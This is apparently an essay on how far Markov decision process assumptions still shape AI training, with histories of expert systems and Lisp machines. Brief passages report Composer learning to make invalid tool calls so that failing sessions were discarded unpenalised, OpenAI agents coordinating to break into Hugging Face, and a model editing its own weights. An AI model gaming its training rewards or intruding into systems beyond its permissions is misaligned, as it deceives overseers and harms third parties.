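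*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that although GRPO gives every token in an answer equal credit, it still distinguishes good steps from bad ones whenever answers in a group begin the same way. Suppose a group of four contains "12 then 14" twice, each with an advantage of +1, and "12 then 15" and "18 then 20" once each, both with an advantage of −1. Across the group, the token "12" gets a total of +1 and "18" gets −1. The paper finds that such overlaps are very common in practice. GRPO then estimates the value of a shared beginning without being designed to, much as the bandit found the +0.3 by averaging.

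*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the critics' view. It finds that supervised and reinforcement training change a model's parameters in nearly the same way, and infers that the two are effectively equivalent. But Chaudhry's gap of 8 to 11 points suggests that similar-looking parameter changes can still produce quite different scores.

### Research that uses the MDP to explain reasoning

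Some researchers who train language models are still interested in the state. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Markovian Thinker* that researchers usually leave the MDP unstated because it seems trivial, although the choice of state greatly affects how much computation is needed. The state is all the text so far, and the usual kind of language model compares each new token with everything before it, so tripling the length of the reasoning takes about nine times as much computation.

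Their system, Delethink, keeps the state short. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens, then Delethink deletes everything except the question, a few opening tokens and the last 4,000 or so, and the model continues from there. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning, and tripling that length only triples the computation. To do well, the model has to learn to write down whatever it will need later. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat one that kept all 24,000 tokens in context. For reasoning that averages 94,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that training would take 7 months on a single H100 chip instead of 27.

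Of all this work, Delethink comes closest to an MDP with a state shorter than the full history. But a passage of 4,000 tokens will practically never recur word for word, so learning depends on the network generalizing across similar passages. Delethink takes the short state from MDP theory but doesn't use a value function. Instead, it scores each chain of reasoning once and compares that score with the others in its group.

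Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, use MDPs to explain why training produces reasoning even though thinking earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world. They add thought states and thought actions to an ordinary MDP and prove that, with discounting, the optimal policy never thinks. A policy that is still improving may think, but policy iteration chooses a thought only if the agent's existing policy does better after it. If the agent would succeed 50% of the time by answering at once and 80% of the time after one thought, and γ is 0.9, the value of thinking first is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.5 without it.

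Hanna and Corrado checked this condition by asking eleven language models to add several four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, got 5% right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when the prompt included the intermediate sums. All eleven models did better with the sums included. But the researchers supplied the correct sums themselves, so the models had little left to do except the last addition. The test shows that good intermediate steps raise the value of a state, but it doesn't show that the models would produce such steps unaided.

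This does use the MDP to state a problem and prove a theorem about it. But it isn't evidence that the formalism shapes training, because DeepSeek had already produced the behaviour the theorem explains.

The MDP therefore seems largely optional for single answers. The most popular published methods don't estimate the value of intermediate states, and treating the whole answer as one action has reduced accuracy little or not at all. The question is still open, though, because the comparisons used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

 

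This assessment would change if a critic that scored individual tokens consistently beat both GRPO and SPPO on long answers and with much larger models, using the same computing budget.

### Agents that use tools

A language model that searches the web or repairs software issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times. It can't choose the complete sequence in advance as a single action, because later commands depend on results it hasn't received yet.

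Researchers usually describe language-model agents with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In their survey, Zhang and colleagues treat single answers as one-step MDPs and tool use as a POMDP with many steps, uncertain transitions and possibly rewards along the way. Another survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), uses MDPs and POMDPs for single agents and Shapley's stochastic games for multiple agents. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also begin from POMDPs.

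The formalism is the standard language for stating the problem, but a paper may define it at the start and make little use of it later. *Strategy-Guided Exploration* calls its tasks POMDPs, then writes the next observation as a function of the last observation and action, with no hidden state. In the paper on diffusion world models, the agent chooses each action based on all past observations and actions. A hidden state still drives the environment, but the agent's side of the problem looks much as it would in a history process.

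The methods that researchers have had to invent are better evidence. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 main methods for credit assignment, the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit for a result. Of these methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 deal wholly or partly with tool-using agents and 21 with reasoning. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If an agent deletes the wrong file on turn 3 and behaves sensibly for the next 61, equal credit penalises the sensible turns as much as the mistake. With a good value function, the estimated chance of success would fall at turn 3, perhaps from 0.6 to 0.1, and the later turns would not be penalised.

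*VETTA* (2026) trains a critic to estimate value for each turn and each token, so that training can distinguish a bad decision from a poorly chosen word. It combines the two estimates, updates the model with PPO, and reports strong results on four agent benchmarks. At least in research, the value function that GRPO removed is in use again.

Hidden states make credit harder to assign, and Zhang proves that a text log may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses tool A when a server is up and tool B when it is down, and always succeeds, but the log doesn't record the server's condition. Perhaps A always works and B works only when the server is down, or perhaps B always works and A works only when the server is up. The logs would be identical, but if the server is up half the time, A's average success rate is 0.5 higher than B's in the first case and 0.5 lower in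 the second. Restoring the same underlying state and trying both tools would show which case is true. Access to the underlying state therefore has a practical use that a text log can't replace.

Few methods seem to take the POMDP this seriously. Two researchers independently coded a fixed set of 42 methods, and only 10 directly addressed the agent's incomplete view of the state. Zhang cautions that the set isn't a random sample, but the result fits the impression that "POMDP" is often a label for any task with several turns.

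Language-model training does not strictly require a Markov decision process. A policy gradient uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens and the reward it received. The environment's transition probabilities drop out of the formula, so GRPO can compare complete attempts at a task whether or not a short Markov state exists. However, the gradient estimates are noisy, and the noise gets worse as tasks get longer.

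MDP theory therefore matters more for long tasks than for single answers, mainly because value functions can help deal with that noise. The case for it is still moderate, since the agent's working state is usually its whole record, or as much of it as fits in the model's context. The case would weaken considerably if comparing complete attempts worked as well as turn-by-turn value estimates on tasks of fifty turns or more, with equal computing power. It would become much stronger if agents on such tasks could work from a short state they wrote themselves, as Delethink's model does in maths, and still do as well as they do with the full record.

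## What survived of expert systems and Lisp machines

Language-model training is changing too quickly for anyone to know which parts of it will last. Expert systems and Lisp machines, Gauthier's examples from AI's past, boomed in the 1980s, so we can check what became of them.

### How an expert system works

An expert system combines facts about a case with if-then rules from specialists. A program called an inference engine applies the rules to the facts. MYCIN, the best-known research example, recommended antibiotics for infections.

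Suppose the workshop's best mechanic is about to retire, and the owner writes down part of what she knows as three rules:

1. If the machine spoils a test part and makes a grinding noise, the bearing is worn.
2. If the bearing is worn and there is a spare in stock, repair the machine today.
3. If the bearing is worn and there is no spare in stock, order one and run the machine at half speed.

In forward chaining, the operator first enters the facts: a spoiled part, a grinding noise and no spare. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the engine adds "the bearing is worn" to the facts. Rule 3 now applies and rule 2 doesn't, so the system recommends ordering a bearing and slowing the machine down. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as whether to repair the machine today. It finds rule 2, which requires a worn bearing, and then rule 1, so it prompts the operator for information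 about the noise and the test part.

Real rules looked similar. The oilfield company Schlumberger's Dipmeter Advisor interpreted the tilt of rock layers around a borehole. One of its rules, which The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems Wall* reproduces, classifies a geological fault as "late" if, among other things, a certain pattern in the readings is over 50 feet long and lies entirely above the fault. The retiring mechanic is realistic too. One of the system's developers recalled that Schlumberger wanted it largely because the company's best interpreter was about to retire. He was speaking at a meeting of industry pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018).

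The mechanic's rules contain no rewards or transition probabilities. In an MDP, the operator uses those to calculate that a Worn machine is worth repairing, while the expert system stores only the conclusion the mechanic reached years ago. If bearings triple in price, value iteration can produce a new policy from the new numbers, but with the expert system somebody has to notice that rule 2 is out of date.

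Developers can reuse the engine for another subject because it is separate from the rules. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) describes EMYCIN as MYCIN without its medical knowledge, and companies later sold similar engines as "shells". According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst's account of the period, any product could handle tens of rules and a good one hundreds, but thousands were a challenge.

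Speed was one difficulty. With 1,000 rules of three conditions each and 500 facts, checking every condition against every fact takes 1.5 million comparisons, and a simple engine repeats them whenever a rule adds a fact. The Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, avoids most of this work by storing earlier matches. A new fact then needs at most 3,000 comparisons, plus some work to combine it with what already matched. When rules share a condition, such as the worn bearing in rules 2 and 3, Rete tests it only once.

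### What a Lisp machine did in hardware

Many early expert systems were written in Lisp, a language from the late 1950s that handles symbols and lists particularly well. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe how developers on the new AI machines could write the specification and the program together, changing both as they went. They thought this approach suited small bodies of knowledge that seldom changed.

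Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers because they needed extra instructions to check the types of values. A Lisp variable can hold a whole number at one moment and a list the next, so the computer has to check two values before adding them. A Lisp machine stored the type alongside the data. In the original design, each 32-bit word had 4 bits for the type, enough for 16 types, and 28 for the data. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991) explains that the hardware could then keep track of changing types with almost no overhead.

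The designers also built common Lisp operations into the processor's instructions. *Symbolics, Inc* reproduces a comparison by Tom Knight, one of the machine's inventors at MIT. A short program for calculating factorials took 10 instructions and 160 bits on the Lisp machine, and 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, the shared computer that Lisp programmers would otherwise have used. Other instructions on the Lisp machine helped with garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs.

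The PDP-10 also used 18-bit memory addresses in Lisp lists, which limited a program to about 262,000 locations. A Lisp machine allowed much larger programs and gave one person a whole computer, with a mouse and windows, at a time when most programmers shared a machine.

### The market forecasts

One forecast put the market for expert systems at $4 billion, but Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that the real market was an order of magnitude smaller, or roughly $400 million. A narrower estimate, in Cutter Information Corp.'s trade newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), is that American vendors of expert-system tools earned about $105 million in 1989. That figure includes consulting but leaves out hardware and most of the work that customers did for themselves.

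Even forecasts for a single year were often too high. The newsletter compared its projections for 1989 with its later estimates of what vendors sold:

| Type of tool | Projected sales | Estimated sales | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 7,000 | 4,500 | 36% |
| Mainframe | 400 | 237 | 41% |
| Lisp-based | 1,100 | 970 | 12% |

The Lisp figures flatter the forecast, because the newsletter had since moved two more products into that category.

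It did better with predictions about trends, marking 8 of its 11 for 1989 as right and another as mostly right. But its marking was generous. It had predicted that Lisp machine vendors and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear" during the year, and it counted this as a success even though it estimated sales of more than 900 such tools. For 1990 it announced that "the AI winter is over", meaning the industry's slump. It predicted that the surviving vendors would soon have prosperous years, but that companies that depended on Lisp would remain in trouble.

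The market-research firm INPUT (1985) made a vaguer forecast that has held up better. It borrowed from Ada Lovelace, who wrote of Charles Babbage's mechanical computer in the 1840s that people first overrate such inventions and then undervalue them. INPUT was certain that expert systems would go through the same cycle but admitted it couldn't tell how far along they were. Gauthier's forecast is similarly vague about timing.

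### What happened to the first expert systems

Gill used a telephone survey to trace a large group of commercial expert systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987 and collect details of each. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, but about a third continued to thrive.

If the losses were steady, keeping a third after five years means losing about 20% a year, and half in just over three years. To know whether that was unusually bad, we would need the same figure for ordinary business software of the time, which companies also replace.

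Gill's explanation matters more here than the rate. His analysis suggests that the short-lived systems fell out of use mainly because users didn't accept them, companies couldn't keep the developers, responsibility passed badly from development to maintenance, and priorities changed. Most do not appear to have failed technically or economically.

The analyst at Software Memories puts more of the blame on the technology, including the difficulty of debugging and maintaining a large set of rules. A commenter there helped the computer maker DEC bring XCON, an expert system that worked out which parts a customer's computer needed, into regular use. The commenter says that whenever XCON's author added new rules, the system tended to go into an endless loop that took hours to fix. The developers eventually gave the rules a counter that forced them to run in a fixed order, although choosing the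 order automatically was supposed to be the great advantage of the approach. DEC still found XCON very useful.

These accounts can be reconciled. A bad handover to maintenance is a managerial failure, but it is much more likely when only the original developer can add a rule without breaking the others. Still, a company that drops a program because its developer has left hasn't found anything wrong with if-then rules. Gill's survey is therefore good evidence about how long particular applications last, but not about how long the ideas behind them last.

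Published success stories gave a more favourable picture. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use, but it relied on publications, and companies rarely publish papers saying they have stopped using a system. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organisations directly, and the replies indicated very little use, often for routine jobs. In another British survey, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had also found that the systems in operation were relatively simple.

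### The rise and fall of the Lisp machine

Researchers at MIT's AI laboratory built the first Lisp machines in the 1970s, and in 1980 two groups founded rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), to sell them. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year, at $100,000 each. Texas Instruments and Xerox later entered the market. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis based partly on interviews with people from the industry, reports $200 million in sales of dedicated Lisp machines in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of the market, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%.

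The decline began almost immediately. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Xerox closed its AI spin-off in 1989, and Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines early in 1991. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. The commercial Lisp machine had lasted about twelve years.

Graylin and colleagues give three reasons for the timing. Symbolics had already sold a machine to nearly everyone who wanted one and could afford it. The Star Wars missile-defence programme had paid for many Symbolics customers' projects, and that money dried up. And Sun Microsystems began selling general-purpose workstations that ran Lisp well enough. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun started at $14,000 and could do many other jobs.

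Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, disputes part of this in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. He says the important money came from DARPA, the American defence research agency, not specifically from Star Wars. He calls the claim that there may have been more Lisp machines than Lisp programmers "hyperbole". But he agrees about the workstations, and adds that people at Symbolics were slow to admit how good workstations had become.

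Many people also blame management, which may explain why Symbolics did badly. The company signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need, and designed its own monitors because its engineers didn't like the ones on sale. But bad management is a less convincing explanation for the whole industry's decline, because Texas Instruments and Xerox, large companies with other businesses, also gave up on Lisp machines. Cheaper general-purpose computers and reduced defence spending affected all of them.

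Workstations can't be the whole explanation either, since they would have hurt the hardware business but left customers free to use Lisp on a Sun. Weinreb says interest in Lisp itself fell too far for workstations alone to explain. He connects the decline to a backlash around 1988 against the exaggerated claims that academics and companies had made for expert systems.

Withington, who worked at Symbolics, maintained in 1991 that Lisp machines still ran Lisp as fast as the newest general-purpose processors, or faster. The claim served his employer's interest, but if true, Lisp machines lost even though nobody had built a better machine for running Lisp. He explained that Symbolics had too few customers to afford the latest chip-making technology, so it was always a few generations behind.

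MDPs don't face this kind of pressure because a definition costs almost nothing to keep, whereas a specialised computer needs enough buyers to pay for the next model. Algorithms that depend on MDPs are more exposed because companies must pay for the computing power to run them, as they do for PPO's critic.

### What lasted

Expert systems outlived the Lisp machines that made them famous. By early 1990, Lisp workstations made up only about a fifth of the hardware in use for expert systems, according to Cutter Information Corp., which thought customers had bought most of those workstations before 1989. The rules ran just as well on IBM mainframes, and vendors' income from mainframe tools had doubled in a year to $22 million.

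Most of the specialist companies disappeared, merged or turned to other work, but a few lasted much longer than people realised. At the 2018 pioneers' meeting, a veteran of IntelliCorp, one of the leading vendors, looked the company up online and found that it still existed, making software for use with SAP's business systems. Franz Inc., which had sold Lisp for ordinary computers since 1984, was also still in business and still depended on the language.

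Lisp is the closest of these survivors to a formalism, and it's about as old as the MDP. It lost its dedicated hardware and most of its commercial following, yet Weinreb later joined a team writing the core of an airline reservation system in it. Other languages have adopted many of its ideas. Weinreb credits it with a large influence on Java and, through Java, on C#, two of the most widely used languages in business. Other computers likewise adopted features of the Lisp machines. Withington noted in 1991 that some of the newest general-purpose processors supported tagged data, and the mouse and windows had become standard on workstations.

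The vendor Inference used Rete in ART, an expert-system shell, and the open-source rules engine Drools now uses a descendant of it. Banks, insurers and other companies use rules engines to keep their business rules separate from the rest of their software, so that they can change a lending limit without rewriting the program. Neuron Data, which sold an expert-system shell, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. Hospital software also applies if-then rules, for instance to warn a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact badly.

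Schlumberger kept its rules too, but combined them with other methods. One of its AI managers told the 2018 meeting that Petrel, the company's software for studying oil reservoirs, used symbolic techniques, neural networks and statistics throughout. He also said the biggest improvement in the Dipmeter Advisor had come from better processing of the raw signals before they reached the rules.

| What people built or used | What became of it |
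|---|---|
| Individual applications | About a third thriving after five years |
| Lisp machines | Off the market or in bankruptcy by 1993 |
| Specialist companies | Mostly gone, with a few still trading in 2018 |
| Lisp | A specialist language whose ideas spread widely |
| Rete | Still in use in modified form |
| If-then rules | Common in business and medical software |

The more abstract items lasted longer, as defenders of the MDP would expect. But the items also differ in other ways. Rules and Lisp are cheap to keep, and both had uses outside AI. The list also leaves out forgotten abstract ideas from the period, so we can't tell from it how often such ideas survive.

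If-then rules did lose their position in AI. In the 1980s, most companies meant these rules when they talked about AI, and now the rules run in systems that hardly anyone calls intelligent. They are still "in use" in two of the three senses, since people teach them and state problems with them, but they no longer shape the leading systems. MDPs could end up the same way, important in inventory planning and maintenance but with very little role in AI.

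Names can be a misleading measure of what survived. The newsletter predicted that "knowledge-based systems" would replace "expert systems" as the usual term by the end of 1990, and many companies now talk about "business rules" instead. Counting papers or products that mention expert systems would therefore exaggerate the decline. For language-model agents, counting mentions of "POMDP" could exaggerate how much the framework is used, because the term is often little more than a label.

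### Whether the engineers would have mentioned MDPs

Gauthier asked whether the people building these systems would have mentioned MDPs. The newsletter's eleven predictions for 1989 suggest that they wouldn't have. The predictions cover mainframes, object-oriented programming, neural networks and software that understands ordinary language, but not MDPs or learning from rewards, even though Q-learning appeared that year.

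A trade newsletter is a poor source of news about academic mathematics, and some researchers, including Barto and Sutton, knew better. But picking out MDPs in the early 1980s would have taken unusual judgement. They were about 25 years old and belonged mainly to another field, operations research, where few people applied them.

So an important part of the next paradigm's mathematics already existed in another field before the old paradigm collapsed. This changes the lesson of Gauthier's horse story. The planner in that story couldn't have foreseen the car, but an AI engineer in 1985 could have read about MDPs in a library. The difficulty was recognising which of the many available ideas would matter.

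Research attention moved from expert systems to systems that learn, and MDPs supplied the mathematics for one kind of learning. But MDPs did not directly replace expert systems. Companies that dropped a rule-based system for configuring computers, for example, didn't generally replace it with a value function.

Neural networks replaced expert systems more directly at the centre of AI, and they too already existed. Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each of a network's parameters. Control engineers had used much the same calculation since the early 1960s. The newsletter predicted that neural networks would attract a lot of research in 1989 but have few commercial uses, and it later judged this prediction correct. According to Phillips,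 Symbolics even sold software for designing them. In 2012, 26 years after the backpropagation paper, a neural network won an image-recognition contest, which persuaded most of the field.

This second case supports the idea that a successor may exist long before it succeeds, but not that it has to come from another field, since neural networks had been a minority interest within AI from early on. The pattern also fits mathematics better than particular methods. Q-learning was a new method for an old kind of problem, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took over within a few years of its introduction in 2017.

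Both cases were also chosen in hindsight because they succeeded. The Japanese government invested heavily in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, during the 1980s as part of its Fifth Generation Project, but Prolog never became the basis of AI. Anyone searching other fields for a successor in 1985 would have found dozens of candidates, most of which failed.

If MDPs are replaced within the next few decades, the replacement may well be in print already. The history process is an obvious candidate, but the replacement could equally come from work in economics or control engineering that AI researchers don't read. About 25 years passed between Bellman's paper and the start of modern reinforcement learning, and again between the backpropagation paper and 2012. A similar delay would bring Bowling and Elelimy's 2025 version of the history process to prominence around 2050. Two cases are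 too few to rely on, and a formalism that starts out inside the field might spread faster.

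## What has happened since 2018 to the nine assumptions

If a replacement can be published decades before it matters, a published alternative to one of Gauthier's assumptions is weak evidence that the assumption has failed. How people build the leading systems is better evidence. An assumption counts as holding if builders of those systems still rely on it by default, as weakened if widely used systems partly depart from it, and as gone if most leading systems do without it. MDPs are one of the nine, and by this standard they are weakened, since training on single answers hardly needs them but training on long tasks benefits from them.

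### Training first, then release

Most models still stop learning when they are released. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes most state-of-the-art systems as static after training. Chatbots such as ChatGPT adapt to a user by taking notes and reading them later, but the model's weights stay the same.

The gap between training and release has narrowed, though. Cursor, the company behind Cursor Tab, also makes Composer, a model that writes and edits code. The article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a recent version rivals leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. It collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards,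 adjusts all the weights, checks that the new version isn't worse, and releases it. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor measured these small gains itself, and each version still stops changing on release.

Test-time training departs further from the assumption, because the weights change while the model processes its input. Suppose a model of the workshop has one weight, equal to the log-odds that the next test part is spoiled, and starts by predicting a probability of 0.1. After each part, the model subtracts its predicted probability from the outcome (1 for spoiled, 0 for sound) and adds the difference to the weight. One spoiled part raises the prediction to 0.21 and a second raises it to 0.37, whereas a model with a fixed weight would keep predicting 0.1.

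Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, did this with language models of up to 3 billion parameters. After every thousand tokens or so, their model updates some of its weights W to reduce its error in predicting the next token:

W ← W − η × (average gradient of the prediction error)

Here η is the step size. Only the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each also has a fixed layer that protects what the model learned earlier. Ordinary attention covers the latest 8,000 tokens. Unlike the usual kind, the original training optimizes the starting weights to predict well after such updates rather than before them.

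On 128,000 tokens of text, the 3-billion-parameter model predicted slightly better than a transformer that could look back at the whole text, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found a pass-key hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, against 99% for the ordinary transformer. Compressing a text into weights loses details. Some of this loss may be avoidable, since *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports over 90% on a pass-key test at eight times the training length, although its largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

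The computation required is another obstacle. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating every weight once on a text of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues' model also goes back to its starting weights for each new document, so it doesn't accumulate experience. *Select-TTT* (2026) traces the idea of using weights as a quick memory to the early 1990s.

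### Stationary data and independent samples

For the first and largest part of training, developers still draw text from a collection they assembled beforehand, which comes close to the assumption. But they deliberately change the mixture during this part. Tandon and colleagues note that large training runs usually have two or more stages, beginning with short passages on all subjects and moving on to long documents.

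Reinforcement learning breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because the model produces its own data and every update changes what it produces. In the workshop, the machine follows the same rules whether or not the operator repairs it. But an operator who never repairs eventually sees only Worn machines, while one who always repairs a Worn machine finds it Worn only a sixth of the time.

That was also true of the Atari programs that Gauthier knew. But Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that reinforcement learning has since become central to the later training of language models, and that standard methods still typically assume fixed tasks and environments. Cursor tries to train each version of Composer on sessions that the same version produced, partly because data from older versions would make training harder.

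The practical reason for shuffling data is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Such forgetting doesn't always happen. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Countdown alone, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of everyday reasoning, stayed stable. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that GRPO may resist forgetting because it trains the model on its own newly generated answers.

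Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a more ambitious remedy that Google researchers have tried. Their model alternates between use and an offline "sleep". During sleep it moves what it recently learned into unused parameters, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones, and then trains on examples it generates itself. When it learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped. The largest model mentioned had 8 billion parameters, and Google hasn't said that any product works this way.

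### Discrete actions

Language models have made discrete actions more common, since they choose each token from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 tokens. What counts as one action depends partly on how the problem is described. According to ZenML's summary of a talk about Composer, the developers treated a whole tool call, such as a search or a file edit, as one action. Such actions are still discrete, although there are too many to list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible strings of ten tokens.

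Robots are the main exception. In 2024 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published π0, a model that uses a method called flow matching to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It starts with random numbers for the next 50 movements. In each of ten small steps, a network estimates which way to shift the numbers, until they form a smooth motion. The movements aren't chosen from a fixed list, so a joint might turn by 3.72 degrees, for example.

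Yet in 2025 the same company reported that converting movements into tokens made training up to five times faster with no loss of performance. Its next model, π0.5, learned from tokens first and added flow matching later. Robot researchers were also using continuous actions well before 2018, so the assumption was never universal. It holds more firmly in today's leading systems, which are mostly language models, than it did in those of 2018.

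### Actions whose effects the designer specifies

In an Atari game, the programmers decided what each button does. A coding agent can run terminal commands whose effects depend on the files and programs on the computer, including programs the agent has just written.

Designers still choose the tools. Cursor's *Composer* describes training the model on problems in large codebases with a given set of search and editing tools. But according to a talk published by AI Engineer, one attempt at a problem may involve hundreds of tool calls and up to millions of tokens. No designer can work out the consequences of so many steps beforehand.

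Jackson and colleagues, for example, originally discarded any training session that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session could never receive a negative reward. The engineers had specified what a valid call does but hadn't considered how an invalid one would affect training. They now count invalid calls as failures.

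The essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* discusses a much larger case, the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents coordinated by sending over 70,000 messages on a message board. The agents that emerged as leaders were mainly those that had found useful information. Posting text is a simple action, but its effects depended on how the other agents responded.

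This is the one assumption that leading systems have clearly dropped. Gauthier's item is about effects, so this holds even if the set of tools is still fixed in most products. An agent that can write and run programs can also make new tools for itself.

### Gradient-based learning

Gauthier suggested neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by random variation and selection, as a possible replacement for gradients. Most researchers thought it hopeless for models with billions of parameters, but *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tried one version on complete language models.

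Their algorithm makes 30 variants of the model by adding small random noise to every parameter, and scores each variant's answers. It then moves the original towards the noise that did well:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ zₙ εₙ

Here θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of variants, εₙ for the noise in variant n, and α for the step size. The score zₙ is the variant's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose four variants change one parameter by +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5 units of noise and earn rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their scores are about 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63, and the average of z × ε is 0.79, so the update increases the parameter. This method saves a great deal of memory because it doesn't trace errors back through the network.

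On Countdown, a model of 7 billion parameters reached 66.8% this way, against 55.1% with PPO. Abdi and colleagues then repeated the comparison with smaller models on four tasks, and GRPO won seven of the eight contests. Both groups tested Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown:

| Accuracy (%) | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |

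GRPO did nearly four times as well in the second study as in the first. The two teams may have measured accuracy differently, but much of the original advantage seems to have come from comparing against a poorly performing version of GRPO.

Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies caused forgetting. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by about 10% from its best level as training continued, and the weights moved roughly a thousand times as far as under GRPO. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, reply that most of this movement has little effect on what the model does. They attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets, and found that the model largely kept its other abilities under suitable settings.

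Ba and colleagues also found that evolution strategies did better than GRPO when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one right answer, although GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more. After training on school maths, GRPO left models below their starting level at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so suppressing rare right answers can lower accuracy over many attempts.

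Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, greatly reduced the computing resources the method needs by building the noise for each matrix of weights from two short lists of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while the two lists together contain 8,192. They used this version to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. They also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. It predicted text better than a gradient-trained transformer with the same number of layers, but the best run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

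Even if evolution strategies became the dominant method, it is debatable how much of the assumption would fail. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, with small enough noise, the evolution-strategies update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters grows. Gauthier's full wording was also "gradient-based learning / local parameter search", and evolution strategies still search close to the current parameters, even though they don't calculate gradients.

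Editing weights directly would be a bigger change. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a blog post reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra altered 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. However, Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* explains that Astra was fixing a known bug, so the gain may largely be ability the bug had hidden. In the preprint, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights, and its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions, and nobody seems to have replicated the result.

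None of this has replaced gradients. Abdi and colleagues describe current methods for the later stages of training as exclusively gradient-based, and the leading models still appear to depend on gradients.

### Parametric models

An operator who remembers only that a Good machine wears out one day in five is using a parametric model, because that is a single number however many machines pass through the workshop. If the operator instead keeps every record and looks up the most similar cases, the model is non-parametric and grows with the data.

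Language models have a fixed number of weights, but attention also stores two lists of numbers for every token the model has read, so that store grows with the text. Tandon and colleagues cite an earlier result that attention is equivalent to a form of test-time training that uses a non-parametric estimator instead of the usual parametric model. This helps explain why the ordinary transformer could find the pass-key and theirs usually couldn't. So the assumption was already only half true of transformers when Gauthier wrote.

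Engineers have since added stores of information outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model searches a collection of documents and reads what it finds. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that also had a store it could add to. The agent handled requests from 97 simulated bank customers, four times each, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it could write itself a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", while its weights stayed frozen.

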